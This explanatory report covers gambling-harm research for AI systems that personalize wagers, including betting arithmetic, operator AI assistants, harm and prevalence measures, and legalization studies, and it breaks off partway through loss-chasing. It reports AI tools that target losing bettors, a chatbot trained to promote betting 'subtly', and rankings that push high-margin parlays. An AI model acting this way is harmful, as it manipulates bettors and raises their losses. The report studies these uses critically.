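# What gambling-harm research implies for AI systems that generate personalized wagers

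## What a personalized wager is and what it costs the bettor

Members of Sportsbet, Australia's largest online bookmaker, can put questions to an AI assistant before they bet. *AI and interactive gambling* (2026), a report by the Australian Communications and Media Authority, the country's online gambling regulator, lists the assistant as a tool for asking about selected races. The Australian Financial Review's *Flutter-owned Sportsbet unleashes AI on gamblers* (2026) describes it as a ChatGPT for gambling recommendations. In its disclaimer, Sportsbet "accepts no liability for losses arising from AI responses", according to SmartCompany's *AI usage surging in Australia's online gambling sector* (2026).

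According to ACMA, bookmakers have used machine learning for over a decade to set odds, and for many years to show different content to different customers. Generative AI, which produces text or images on request, now also lets them converse with customers.

A personalized wager is a bet, stake, bonus or betting prompt that a system chooses or writes for one person using data about that person. The data may be years of past bets or only the sentence the person has just typed. A bet that every visitor sees is not personalized, however it is priced. Sportsbet's home page is a clearer example than its assistant, because the company feeds real-time customer data into recommendation engines that decide which content and odds each person sees.

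### Stake, odds and house edge

The stake is the money a bettor risks, and the odds set what a winning bet pays. American sportsbooks commonly offer odds of −110 on a bet with two roughly equally likely results, which means the bettor stakes $110 to win $100. A winning ticket returns $210, or 1.909 times the stake.

Suppose a bettor stakes $110 to win $100, and the chance of winning is exactly one half. Over two such bets, the bettor on average wins $100 once and loses $110 once. That is a loss of $10 on $220 staked, about 4.5%. This percentage is the house edge, the share of each stake that the operator keeps on average. The expected loss is the house edge multiplied by the stake, here $5 on a $110 bet. It is an average over many bets and a poor guide to the result of any one evening.

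A bettor has to win 52.4% of bets at −110 to break even (110 divided by 210). Someone who knows more than the bookmaker can do that, and must then decide how much to stake. *A statistical theory of optimal decision-making in sports betting* points to the classic answer, Kelly's formula, which sets the size of a bet from the chance of winning it. For an even chance at −110, the formula gives a negative result, which means the best stake is zero.

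Outsiders can estimate a bookmaker's margin from published odds alone. Each price implies a probability (52.4% at −110), and the implied probabilities of all possible results add up to more than 100%; the excess is the margin. It averaged 4.6% for simple win, draw or lose bets on 2014 soccer World Cup matches and was much higher for more complex bets on the same matches.

### Parlays and microbets

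A parlay (an accumulator in Britain, a multi-bet in Australia) is one bet on several outcomes, called legs, that pays only if all of them happen. When the legs are independent, their payouts and chances both multiply, so the bookmaker's edge compounds. Four legs at −110 pay about 13.28 times the stake, with a 1 in 16 chance of winning. The average return is 13.28 divided by 16, or 83 cents on the dollar, an expected loss of about 17%.

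| Legs, each an even chance at −110 | A win returns (times the stake) | Chance of winning | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.91 | 1 in 2 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 3.64 | 1 in 4 | 8.9% |
| 4 | 13.28 | 1 in 16 | 17.0% |
| 6 | 48.41 | 1 in 64 | 24.4% |
| 10 | 643.08 | 1 in 1,024 | 37.2% |

Nothing in the price of any single leg has changed between the top row and the bottom one.

Legs from the same game are rarely independent. A team is more likely to win if its quarterback throws three touchdowns, so the operator needs a model of the whole game to price the combination, and the bettor can't check that price by multiplying the odds of the individual legs. Flutter, which owns both Sportsbet and the American sportsbook FanDuel, told shareholders in its *Q4 and Fiscal Year 2025 Earnings* (2026) that it was uniquely placed to price such correlated bets in real time.

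Flutter's results also give an idea of how far the average price has moved from 4.5%. FanDuel's structural revenue margin, roughly the share of stakes it would keep if sports results matched expectations, was 14.2% in 2025. FanDuel kept 19% over the football season, a percentage point more than it had expected, according to Flutter's *FLUT Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. On the call, the chief executive, Peter Jackson, spoke of "our dependence on the parlay market". These margins are gross, and some of the money goes back to customers as promotions. FanDuel's net margin in the last quarter of 2025 was 8.9%.

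An operator has a reason to limit its margin. Jackson said the long run of high margins had led customers to stop betting, and FanDuel's total stakes grew only 3% that quarter, less than the company had hoped.

A microbet is a bet on the next small event in a game, such as the next pitch or point, and it settles within seconds or minutes. *Mapping Youth Awareness of Sports Betting Advertising*, a study of marketing around the 2022 World Cup, describes how a bettor can place several of these bets in one match and learn each result almost at once. A $20 bet at a 5% edge costs $1 on average, so sixty of them cost $60. A few hundred dollars will usually cover the $1,200 in stakes, because winnings go toward later bets. The cost is hard to notice because a bettor with an even chance of winning $18 or losing $20 on each bet still finishes a session of sixty ahead about 35% of the time. Fast bets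 may also do harm beyond the money lost, since quick results can strengthen the habit of betting.

### What a system can tailor

A person's expected loss over a month is the number of bets, times the average stake, times the house edge, minus the value of any bonuses. A system that personalizes wagers can influence every term by choosing which bets the person sees, what stake to suggest, which bonuses to offer, and when and in what words to prompt the person to bet.

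The choice of bet changes the bookmaker's edge. ACMA reports that Betby, a betting software supplier, told journalists its tools rank content by a customer's past activity and current actions and by what similar customers do. If such a ranking moves four-leg parlays to the top of someone's screen and the person bets on one, the edge rises from 4.5% to 17% on the same stake. Before the 2026 World Cup, an interviewee told SBC News (2026) that bookmakers would do all they could to steer customers to bet builders, which combine several outcomes from one match into a parlay, and that these bets are "predominantly high margin".

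A suggested stake can be as simple as a number already filled in when the bet slip opens. ACMA's catalogue has no example of an operator personalizing this number, but the prediction needed to do so already exists. FanDuel's *Response to Senator Blumenthal and Representatives Foushee and Tonko's Request for Information* (2026) describes a machine-learning system that compares each deposit with the customer's established pattern. FanDuel uses it to prompt people to consider depositing less. A company could use the same prediction to suggest a little more.

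Individual tailoring is best documented for bonuses. A bonus bet is a free or subsidized bet that an operator gives to prompt more betting. Tabcorp, Australia's second-largest online betting company, has technology that "automatically populates in-app offers for every customer on a daily basis", in words ACMA quotes, based on behavior, interests and the season. According to MobileSyrup's *DraftKings is using AI to target losing bettors with ads* (2026), DraftKings, a large American sportsbook, trained a model on customers' betting records to aim promotions at people with a history of losing.

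A bonus bet is worth less than its face value. Many bonus bets pay the winnings but not the stake, so a $200 bonus bet with an even chance of winning at −110 pays about $182 half the time and is worth about $91. Conditions lower the value further. *Emergent gambling advertising*, a review of research on betting marketing, describes a sign-up offer that Hing and colleagues had analyzed. Bettors had to stake $1,000 of their own money for a chance to win from a $200 bonus bet. If they staked the $1,000 on single bets at −110, they would lose about $45 on average, and the bonus would still leave them slightly ahead. If they used four-leg parlays, they would lose about $170, more than the bonus is worth. The offer can therefore leave bettors better or worse off on average, depending on which bets the app shows them.

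Timing and wording mostly affect the number of bets. ACMA reproduces a Facebook advertisement that paired a user's favorite team with discounted odds for signing up. In 2025 Sportsbet launched a chatbot that imitated an Australian football commentator, and journalists reported that its makers had trained it to promote the bookmaker "subtly". Where the prompt appears also matters. *Bola Group launches WhatsApp betting platform Chatbet in Africa* (Goldsmith, 2026) describes a product that puts sports betting inside a messaging app, next to the user's conversations with friends and family.

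These effects multiply. A person who places ten $20 single bets a month at −110 loses about $9 on average. If personalization moves that person to fifteen $25 bets a month, all of them four-leg parlays, the expected loss rises to about $64, seven times as much. This is a constructed example that assumes the person follows every nudge, and the arithmetic doesn't show how often real customers do.

### Ranking bets and composing them

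A recommender chooses among bets the operator has already listed and priced. The model scores each bet for a given customer, typically by how likely that customer is to place it, and the app shows the highest-scoring bets.

In outline, a customer types a request to a generative assistant, and a language model turns it into a set of legs. The operator's software checks that it offers those legs and prices the combination, and the model writes a reply that includes the result. FanDuel's AceAI is the best-known example. At its launch, as Daily Racing Form described it, a customer could ask for a parlay that combined a touchdown by the quarterback Lamar Jackson with six assists by the basketball player Jayson Tatum, and AceAI would assemble the bet. It could also answer questions about players' scoring in recent games. FanDuel opened it to about 1% of its customers at first, for American football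 and basketball only.

Personalized wagers differ from a standard betting menu partly in scale. A game with 200 propositions to bet on allows nearly 65 million four-leg parlays. That is too many for customers to browse or traders to write up, but an assistant can pick one that fits what a person has just asked for and explain why it looks attractive. The odds still come from the operator's pricing model, so a fluent explanation may well change how good the bet seems without changing the operator's edge.

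Bookmakers offered custom bets before they had language models. Through a service called request-a-bet, customers of British bookmakers posted a combination they wanted on Twitter, and if the bookmaker was willing to quote odds, anyone could take the bet. *A Content Analysis of Gambling Operators’ Twitter Accounts* counted 963 posts of requested odds over three days in August 2018, about two thirds of all promotional posts from ten operators. The next most common type, boosted odds, had 130.

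Requests of this kind are the closest available evidence on what people ask for when they can design their own bet, and on what it costs them. The bets that Twitter users requested offered an average payoff of £56.50 for each £1 risked (the median was £9, so a few very long shots pulled the average up). They tended to feature star players from the best teams. Only 9.7% of them paid off, mostly those at short odds. The bookmakers' margin was 43.7%, about eight times the margin on ordinary soccer bets, and 74.6% on the bets at longer odds. The 74.6% figure is imprecise, because bets at long odds win so seldom that a few more winners would change it a lot. Still, the overall margin of 43.7% is well above the 17% on the four-leg parlay at −110. Operators could work out from their own records whether today's assistants compose bets with a similar margin.

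Newall, Cassidy and colleagues (2021) surveyed 789 online sports and horse racing bettors and compared their use of custom bets with their scores on several gambling scales. These included the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), a nine-question survey that researchers use to measure problem gambling, and a measure of the illusion of control, the belief that one can influence or predict chance events. Philip Newall's surveys are well suited to showing who buys custom bets, but a survey taken at a single moment can't show whether the bets changed the people who buy them.

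Interviews offer a hint that parlays can add to a gambler's usual bets instead of replacing them. Most of the Australian gamblers interviewed for *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences* said that newer types of bet had greatly increased their opportunities to gamble. One of them, who bet modestly and had not sought treatment, placed the usual bets and then added a couple of multi-bets (parlays) at a dollar a leg.

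### What operators run in 2026

ACMA sorts the industry's uses of AI into four groups: setting odds, personalizing services and promotions, creating content and features such as chatbots, and detecting harmful or fraudulent behavior. Its examples come from company announcements, interviews, journalism and research up to December 2025. ACMA concedes that some commentary is speculative and that some providers are reluctant to disclose what they do. Much of the evidence is therefore what companies chose to advertise, which probably overstates how well the tools work and leaves out uses that would look bad.

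Conversational tools are nonetheless spreading. In June 2024, GIMO's *NetBet Sport Launches Bet AI Assistant* (2024) announced what it called the industry's first AI betting assistant, which could look up odds and rules and help users place bets. Ladbrokes Australia has Form Genius, which answers questions about runners and jockeys. AceAI has grown since its trial and had passed 158,000 queries when FanDuel added soccer for the 2026 World Cup, according to Hello Rookie's *FanDuel’s AceAI Betting Assistant Hits 158,000 Queries*. That is a small number for a company that counted about 3.5 million users of its spending dashboard during the 2024–25 football season. But Flutter told shareholders in February 2026 that it was investing in "more intuitive bet building, smarter personalization, and richer live engagement", and in September FanDuel launched AI research tools and a new loyalty program,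 according to *FanDuel Adds Rewards Club, AI Tools Ahead of NFL Season* (2026).

A broader survey found that gambling companies used AI mostly out of customers' sight. *The State of AI in Gaming 2026* (2026), produced by the International Gaming Institute at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas and the accounting firm KPMG, drew on answers from 83 gambling companies between December 2025 and March 2026. Of the 81 that named the types of AI they used, 81.5% had generative AI, 66.7% had conversational AI such as chatbots, and 32.1% had AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own. Technology, security and product development made up nearly half of the AI activity. Customer-facing functions made up 18.2%, and their main use of generative AI was customer service. The researchers concluded that customer-facing AI had not yet become a clear priority.

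That conclusion is weaker evidence about online betting than it seems. Only 39 of the 83 companies were operators, and 28 of those ran casinos, lotteries or other physical venues, which leaves about 11 online operators. Online companies reported noticeably more customer-facing activity than land-based ones. The institute also surveyed 113 gambling regulators and their staff, who most often named customer-facing functions as where their licensees used AI. The researchers took this as a sign that regulators have an incomplete view of the industry. That may be partly true, but regulators who deal with online sportsbooks could also be right about the companies they regulate.

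### Assistants from outside the bookmaker

Many people who ask an AI what to bet on use a tool that doesn't belong to a bookmaker. *Sports Betting Goes Agentic* describes several startups that sell analysis and tips. Monster.bet charges $77 a month for MonsterGPT, a chatbot that gathers sports data from the web, uses a separate algorithm to predict winners, and adapts its analysis to the user's betting history. Rithmm, from $30 a month, lets users build prediction models without writing code. Sire's software agents place bets during matches from a cryptocurrency wallet, and its customers buy shares in the pool of bets and divide any profit. The blockchain company Zilliqa abandoned an agent that picked horse-race winners because coordinating the agent, the wallet and the betting sites took too long.

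An operator's assistant can offer only the operator's own bets at its own prices, and the operator earns more when the customer loses more. A subscription service earns the same fee whether its customers win or lose, and it can in principle tell them that a price is bad or that another bookmaker has a better one. ACMA mentions the view that such tools may trouble operators by helping gamblers find more profitable bets, and the risk that the tools give people false confidence.

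The second possibility looks more likely for a casual bettor because of the fee. Suppose MonsterGPT raised a person's winning rate at −110 from 50% to 55%, which would be exceptional. The person would gain 5% of each stake on average, and would have to place 77 bets of $20 every month just to cover the subscription. Bookmakers also ban some winning bettors. Seven of the Australian gamblers in the interview study were banned after they won, so they now bet only on an exchange, where customers bet against one another.

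## Problem gambling and gambling harm

An expected loss of $64 a month, as in the constructed example above, doesn't show whether the gambling does any damage. One household would hardly notice the loss, while another would pay the electricity bill late because of it. Researchers therefore measure the effects of gambling separately from its cost, using overlapping terms. Gambling disorder is a psychiatric diagnosis, problem gambling usually means a high score on a questionnaire, and gambling harm is any damage that gambling does to finances, health, relationships or work.

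### The diagnosis and the score

The American Psychiatric Association defines gambling disorder in the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5, as persistent gambling that leads to significant distress or impairment. A clinician makes the diagnosis if at least four of nine criteria apply within the same twelve months. The person:

1. needs to bet more and more money to get the same excitement;
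2. becomes restless or irritable when trying to cut down or stop;
3. has tried repeatedly to control, reduce or stop gambling, and failed;
4. thinks about gambling much of the time, for instance reliving old bets or planning the next one;
5. often gambles when anxious, guilty, depressed or otherwise distressed;
6. often returns another day to win back lost money;
7. lies to hide how much gambling is going on;
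8. has lost or endangered an important relationship, job or career opportunity because of gambling;
9. relies on other people for money when gambling has led to a financial emergency.

Gambling disorder is mild if a person meets four or five criteria, moderate at six or seven, and severe at eight or nine. The diagnosis doesn't apply if a manic episode explains the gambling better. No criterion mentions a sum of money or a kind of bet. A bookmaker's records can show rising stakes and a quick return after a loss, but not whether a customer lies about gambling. So two customers with identical betting histories may differ in whether they have the disorder.

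Clinical interviews with thousands of people would cost too much, so population surveys mostly rely on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). Its nine questions ask how often in the past year a person has bet more than they could afford to lose, needed larger bets for the same excitement, gone back to win back losses, borrowed money or sold something to gamble, felt they might have a problem, had stress or other health problems from gambling, been criticized for it, had money problems because of it, or felt guilty about it. Each answer scores from 0 for "never" to 3 for "almost always".

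The table shows the standard bands with 2025 results from the *Gambling Survey for Great Britain*, the official survey by the Gambling Commission, the country's gambling regulator.

| PGSI score | Band | Share of all adults | Share of adults who gambled in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sign of a problem | 86.3% (includes people who don't gamble) | 76.9% |
| 1–2 | Low risk | 7.8% | 13.2% |
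| 3–7 | Moderate risk | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| 8 and over | Problem gambling | 2.4% | 4.0% |

People with the same score can be in quite different situations. A person can score 8 by answering "sometimes" to eight questions, or by answering "almost always" to two and "most of the time" to a third. The score is a screening tool, and a person who scores 8 may or may not meet four of the DSM-5 criteria.

### Harm without a disorder

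Suppose a warehouse worker who normally bets $5 at a time bets the $900 rent money on one match and loses. The worker borrows on a credit card, pays a late fee, quarrels with a partner who thought the rent was paid, and then stops betting. The household is still short $900, but perhaps only two of the nine diagnostic criteria apply, lying and endangering a relationship, which is too few for a diagnosis. Answering "sometimes" to the questions about affordability, borrowing, money problems and guilt gives a PGSI score of 4.

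The Gambling Commission asks about such consequences directly. Six of its questions cover things that may be harmful depending on how often they happen, such as cutting back on food or bills, using savings or credit, and lying to family. Four more cover severe events: bankruptcy or the loss of something like a home or car, the breakdown of a close relationship, violence or abuse, and crime to pay for gambling. According to the Commission's *Exploring demographic differences in adverse consequences from gambling* (2026), 11.7% of 12,194 past-year gamblers reported at least one of the six milder consequences and 2.7% reported a severe one. The share reporting a milder consequence was 3.6% among people who scored 0 on the PGSI and 92.7% among those who scored 8 or more.

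These rates imply that most people who report some harm are not problem gamblers. Of every 1,000 past-year gamblers, about 117 report at least one milder consequence. Of those 117, about 37 score 8 or more, 52 score 1 to 7, and 28 score 0. Researchers call this the prevention paradox, in which a large group at low risk can account for more cases than a small group at high risk.

The paradox depends on counting people equally, whether they once cut back on restaurant meals or lied, borrowed and missed work all year. Cutting back isn't specific to gambling, since buying a concert ticket also means spending less on something else. Of those who reported any of the six consequences, 41% reported only one. In *Measuring gambling-related harm* (2026), the Gambling Commission defended the measure by showing that people with at least one consequence had lower wellbeing and were twice as likely to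 report suicidal thoughts or attempts (20.9% against 10.4%). But that group had a median PGSI score of 4, against 0 for everyone else, so the comparison can't show that a single mild consequence indicates real damage. It also can't show whether the gambling trouble or the poor health came first, as the Commission acknowledges.

The evidence that income matters is more persuasive. In the Commission's model, people with a PGSI score of 3 have a 1.5% chance of a severe consequence if they live in a lower-income household, and a 0.7% chance if they live in a higher-income one. Only 138 people in the sample reported a severe consequence, so the ratio is uncertain, but it makes sense that the same loss does more damage to a household with no savings to absorb it.

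Gambling also harms people who never place a bet. In the 2025 survey, 43.2% of adults said that someone close to them gambled. Of those adults, 4.8% (about 2% of all adults) had suffered a severe consequence of that person's gambling, most often the breakdown of a relationship.

### How many people have a problem

The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling (2024) pooled surveys from many countries. It estimated that 46.2% of adults gamble in a given year, that gambling may adversely affect about 448.7 million adults, and that around 80 million of these have gambling disorder or problematic gambling. The 448.7 million includes anyone with at least one symptom or bad consequence of gambling. *Associations Between Coping Strategies and Gambling Disorders in University Students* repeats these estimates. *Research priorities in gambling* cites a meta-analysis that estimates 1.41% of the world's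 adults have problem gambling.

Pooling surveys doesn't remove their biases, which can be large. *Differences amongst estimates of the UK problem gambling prevalence rate* notes that British estimates reported in 2022 ranged from 0.2% in a telephone survey to 2.8% in an online one. Estimates still differed for 2024, when the Health Survey for England put problem gambling at 1% and the gambling regulator's survey put it at 2.7% (SBC News, 2026), although both used the PGSI.

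For the health survey, interviewers visit people at home and ask about many subjects, including gambling, on a form that respondents can fill in themselves. The Gambling Commission invites people by letter to complete a gambling survey online or on paper. The health survey could underestimate gambling if people hide it when an interviewer or a spouse is in the room, and the Commission's survey could overestimate it if people who gamble are keener to answer a survey about gambling.

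In *Three Experiments on the Causes of Differences in Estimates of Gambling*, Sturgis, Kuha and colleagues (2025) invited 6,745 members of a research panel to take a survey. They randomly varied whether the invitation mentioned gambling or health, whether people answered online or by telephone, and whether the questionnaire used a short or long list of gambling activities. Mentioning gambling raised the share who reported gambling by 4 percentage points. Answering online raised the share with a score above zero on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) by 4.4 points, an increase of nearly half. The longer list made no significant difference.

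Sturgis and colleagues estimate that the topic and the online format together add 5 to 6 percentage points to the share scoring above zero. In 2023 the gambling survey's figure (14.3%) was 9.9 points higher than that of a face-to-face psychiatric survey (4.4%), so 4 to 5 points remain unexplained. The experiments also don't show which figure is closer to the truth, since one bias raises the online estimate and the other lowers the interview estimate. They measured the effect on any score above zero, and the effect on scores of 8 or more, the figure that politicians quote, could be different.

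Dan Waugh, a consultant to the gambling industry, argues in *Across the line* that the Gambling Survey for Great Britain overstates participation in casinos, betting exchanges and football pools, where operators' records provide a check, and that this implies a fault in the whole sample. He adds that the telephone experiment reveals little about the health survey, whose respondents write down their own answers. The first objection is a good one, though it bears more directly on participation than on problem gambling. Bryce (2026), writing as the Gambling Commission's head of statistics, said the Commission was looking into the discrepancies.

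Campaigners have taken the opposite side. In *New GSGB data*, Gambling with Lives, a charity founded by bereaved families, treats the survey as the best estimate of the damage. The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which oversees official statistics, took a middle position. It found the survey fit to publish but wanted its possible bias made plain to readers. In November, the Commission was reported to have met six of the OSR's nine recommendations, but it still had to explain the bias more clearly (Tupikova, 2026, *OSR Tells Gambling Commission to Flag GSGB Survey Bias*). A quarterly release in December carried a warning that the survey may overestimate participation (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission GSGB*).

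The level of problem gambling is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or more. Allowing for sampling error, the 2.4% estimate for 2025 could be anywhere from 1.9% to 2.8%, or 1.0 to 1.5 million adults. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) gives that same range, so it appears to account for sampling error but not for the dispute over method. The health survey's 1% would mean about half a million adults.

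Patterns within the surveys are more dependable. Wardle (2026), in *GSGB*, compared the two and found that online casino games, online slots and gambling machines were associated with PGSI scores of 8 or more in both, after adjusting for the number of gambling activities people took part in. Online sports betting was associated with higher scores in general, but its association with scores of 8 or more did not meet the same strict statistical threshold in either survey. Sports betting may therefore be less dangerous on average than slots, though these surveys don't separate a weekly bet on the match result from a run of microbets. In the 2025 gambling survey, among people who gambled, those aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to have a gambling problem (10.4%). The rate was 4.5% among adults in England's most deprived areas, compared with 1.2% in the least deprived.

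### A few customers supply most of the revenue

Bookmakers' records include gambling that people may not admit to. For the *Patterns of Play* project, the economists David Forrest and Ian McHale analyzed a year of data from about 140,000 online accounts at seven British operators. Most accounts lost modest sums, and a small minority provided most of the revenue. But records from a single operator can miss heavy gamblers, because someone who spreads their betting across four bookmakers can look like four moderate customers.

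American figures also show revenue concentrated among a small share of customers. *Sensible sports betting* (Sasaki, Cohen and Rose-Berman, 2026), a policy brief for the American Institute for Boys and Men, cites a Wall Street Journal review in which 0.5% of one large sportsbook's customers generated more than 70% of its revenue. In a dataset from outside the United States, 5% to 7% of customers generated roughly 80% of fixed-odds sports betting revenue. At the other end, 60% of those who bet on the 2023–24 American football season accounted for 1% of what sportsbooks earned from it.

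Such lopsided figures follow from the formula for expected loss, because a customer who is somewhat above average in number of bets, stake and house edge is far above average on the product. Take 1,000 customers:

| Customers | Bets a month | Stake | House edge | Expected loss each | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | $10 | 4.5% | $0.45 | 1% |
| 350 | 10 | $20 | 4.5% | $9 | 11% |
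| 50 | 100 | $50 | 10% | $500 | 88% |

In the table's invented example, the 50 heaviest bettors place ten times as many bets as the middle group, at two and a half times the stake and a little over twice the house edge, so they lose about 55 times as much. This shows that 5% of customers can supply nearly all of the revenue even if none of them is extremely rich or has a gambling disorder.

In real accounts, luck exaggerates how much of a bookmaker's revenue comes from a few customers. If one customer loses $100 and another wins $50, the bookmaker's revenue is $50 and the first customer has supplied 200% of it. Some of the biggest losers in any one year are ordinary customers who had bad luck. A concentration figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the period was and whether the same people remained the biggest losers.

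Bank records help show whether people who lose heavily can afford their losses. *The association between gambling and financial, social and health outcomes in big financial data* (Muggleton et al., 2021) used anonymous data on up to 6.5 million customers of a British bank over as long as seven years. It measured gambling as a share of monthly income and compared it with 31 outcomes. The median gambler spent £125 in a year and the mean was £1,345, while the top 1% spent 58% of their income.

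An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of income spent on gambling was associated with a 51.5% higher rate of taking payday loans and a 97.5% higher rate of missing a mortgage payment. Heavier gamblers were also more likely to become unemployed later, and those with the highest spending had substantially higher mortality. Some of the associations began at low levels of spending, with no obvious threshold below which gambling was harmless.

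The study is strong evidence that heavy gambling and financial trouble occur in the same people, but even with its large sample, its design can't show that one causes the other. A failing marriage or job may lead a person to gamble more, and impulsive people may both gamble and miss payments. The bank's data also include payments to gambling companies but not cash bets, and money paid into a betting account isn't necessarily lost.

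### What happened when American states legalized betting

In 2018 the United States Supreme Court struck down the federal ban on sports betting. Sasaki and colleagues report that 39 states have since legalized it, and that the amount Americans bet legally grew from $4.8 billion in 2017 to about $148 billion in 2024. Because states legalized at different times, economists can compare changes in a state that has just legalized with changes over the same months in states that haven't. If missed loan payments rise by 5% in the newly legalized state and 2% in the others, economists attribute 3 percentage points to legalization. This assumes that missed payments would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. The pandemic and its relief payments make that assumption harder to check.

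*Gambling Away Stability* (2024), by Scott Baker, Justin Balthrop and colleagues, applied this design to the transactions of more than 200,000 households. Betting spread quickly after legalization, and households paid for it by saving less, not by cutting other gambling or consumption. According to Sasaki and colleagues, each dollar spent on sports betting reduced investment contributions by 99 cents. The most affected were financially constrained households, whose credit card debt rose and who overdrew their accounts more often.

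Brett Hollenbeck, Poet Larsen and Davide Proserpio, in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (2024), used credit records and found that the average credit score fell by about 0.3% in states that legalized, a small drop. In states with online betting, bankruptcies rose by 28% and debt in collections by 8%. These effects appeared about two years after legalization. In-person betting alone had much weaker effects.

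The estimated 28% increase in bankruptcy is large for the share of adults who bet. About 10% of American adults bet on sports online in 2025. If they accounted for the whole increase and had started with the same bankruptcy rate as everyone else, their rate would have had to rise nearly fourfold. A small group of heavy losers could produce such a rise because bankruptcy is rare, but Sasaki and colleagues note that some researchers think the headline estimates are too high. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, because savings and credit records, two independent kinds of data, both show it.

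In January 2026, Sasaki and colleagues summarized research on effects beyond household finances. A study of individual financial data in 11 states found about 20% more spending on mass-market alcohol and about 75% more calls to gambling helplines, though the increase in calls may partly reflect more advertising of the helplines. Another study found that substantiated reports of child maltreatment rose by 5% to 7%, almost entirely where people could bet by phone. The rise in domestic violence after an unexpected home loss in professional football was about nine percentage points larger in states with legal betting, though other researchers think that violence may fall when a favored home team wins.

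Some results show little or no harm. Legalization was associated with better mental health among men aged 18 to 24, worse mental health among men aged 30 to 34, and no clear change among women. A study that followed 112 sports bettors for two years found no significant increase in problem gambling in states that legalized, but with so few people it could easily have missed one. An increase from 4% to 6%, for example, would add about one case to a group of 56.

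### Entertainment within one's means

Gambling companies say that they sell entertainment and that most customers gamble within their means. The second claim is well supported. More than three quarters of Britain's past-year gamblers score 0 on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), and most football bettors in the United States spend so little that sportsbooks earn almost nothing from them.

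The British average, however, includes many people who only buy lottery tickets. In the Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain (Annual Report 2025)*, 47% of adults had gambled in the past four weeks, but only 27% had gambled on something other than lottery draws. At least one in five people who play online slots experience problem gambling, at least five times the rate among all past-year gamblers. Many of them also gamble in other ways, so slots may not be the cause. Even so, a company that sells fast online products can't rely on an average that includes lottery players.

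Customers have mixed opinions of their gambling. Asked to rate their most recent gambling from 0 (hated it) to 10 (loved it), 42% gave a score above the midpoint, 36% chose the midpoint and 22% went below it. When asked why they gamble, 84% named the chance of winning big money and 69% named fun. People who gamble for the money are not choosing entertainment at a known price, and the price is hard to see in custom bets like those requested on Twitter.

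Studies of legalization measure its net effect, and they show that savings fell and bankruptcies rose. Neither would have happened if legal sportsbooks had only taken over bets that people were already placing. The industry's argument that legalization mostly moves betting from illegal bookmakers to companies that pay tax and can offer protections is partly right, and a ban would send some customers back to illegal bookmakers.

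Public-health researchers start by looking at where gambling revenue and harm are concentrated. Even if most customers are fine, as the industry claims, most revenue could come from a few who may not be. Heavy spending doesn't prove harm, though, because a wealthy fan can lose $500 a month without trouble. Measuring how much revenue comes from people who can't afford their losses would require linking bookmakers' records of losses to banks' records of income.

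The other disagreement is about how long gambling problems last. Sasaki and colleagues stress that risky gambling is often an episode, brought on by a losing streak or a bad month, and that many people move in and out of it. Suppose 4% of a bookmaker's customers are in trouble in any year, and each year a quarter of them recover for good while the same number of other customers get into trouble for the first time. After ten more years, 14% of customers will have been in trouble at some point, even though the bookmaker could truthfully report every year that 96% were fine.

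## Loss-chasing

A losing streak can become an episode of problem gambling when a person responds to each loss by gambling more. The sociologist Henry Lesieur described this pattern in *The chase* (1977), a study of men who gambled in barrooms, poolrooms, casinos and at race tracks. The men kept gambling to "get even", and chased harder the more they had lost. Each attempt used up another way of raising money, leaving them with larger debts and fewer options the next time. Lesieur treated the chase as another name for compulsive gambling, and researchers still cite the book as the origin of the idea.

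### What counts as chasing

Loss-chasing is continuing or returning to gamble, or staking more, in order to win back lost money. Because this definition depends on the gambler's motive, a bookmaker's records can't distinguish someone who loses $20 and bets another $20 to recover it from someone who makes the same bets because the match is exciting.

*Behavioural expressions of loss-chasing in gambling* (Banerjee, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reviews how researchers have measured loss-chasing, and counts 39 studies of chasing between sessions and 38 of chasing within one. To measure chasing between sessions, researchers ask people whether they go back another day to recover losses, or measure how soon they return and how much more they stake. To measure it within a session, they look for people who play on, take bigger risks, raise their stakes or play faster. The DSM-5 criterion for chasing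 covers only returning another day, so a person who loses $50, deposits $500 the same evening and loses that too has chased but doesn't meet the criterion.

Some people raise their stakes by a strict plan, such as the martingale, in which the gambler doubles the stake after each loss and returns to the starting stake after each win. *Understanding Gambling Behavior and Risk Attitudes Using Cryptocurrency-based Casino Blockchain Data* (2020) describes a gambler who did this with a starting stake of 0.2 ether (a cryptocurrency), then lost six bets in a row and stopped. Under this plan, any win recovers the earlier losses and leaves a profit of 0.2 ether, while six straight losses cost 12.6 ether. If each bet has an even chance of winning, six straight losses happen on average once in 64 attempts, and the other 63 attempts earn 0.2 ether each, which also adds up to 12.6. Doubling therefore replaces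 many small losses with a rare large one without changing the average result, which in a casino is a loss.

A gambler is chasing only if a loss changes what they do, so persistence alone is not chasing. Chen, Doekemeijer and colleagues (2022), in *Winning and losing in online gambling*, cite three studies of simulated gambling in which people with more severe gambling problems played longer than others, but whether they had won or lost over the previous 30 rounds made no difference to when they stopped.

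The gambler's fallacy is the belief that, for example, black is due after five reds. Studer, Limbrick-Oldfield and Clark (2015), in *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!*, separated it from chasing in three experiments with a simulated roulette game. In all three, participants became less likely to pick an outcome the longer it had been coming up, as the fallacy predicts. In the second experiment they also chose how much to bet, and they were more likely to bet high the longer they had been losing. In the other two they rated their confidence instead, and it didn't rise with the length of a losing streak. People seem to have staked more without feeling surer of winning, which fits a wish to recover the money better than a belief that their luck was about to turn.

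### Why people chase

The best-developed explanation is that people want to break even. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in prospect theory that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, often the amount they started with. By their 1992 estimates, a gain of x dollars is worth x^0.88 to a person, and a loss of x dollars is worth −2.25·x^0.88. A loss weighs more than an equal gain because of the multiplier, but each further dollar lost hurts a little less than the one before because of the exponent.

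The standard bet risks $110 to win $100, with an even chance of winning. For a bettor who has neither won nor lost so far, winning is worth about 58 and losing about −141. The average is −42, and not betting is worth 0, so the bettor refuses.

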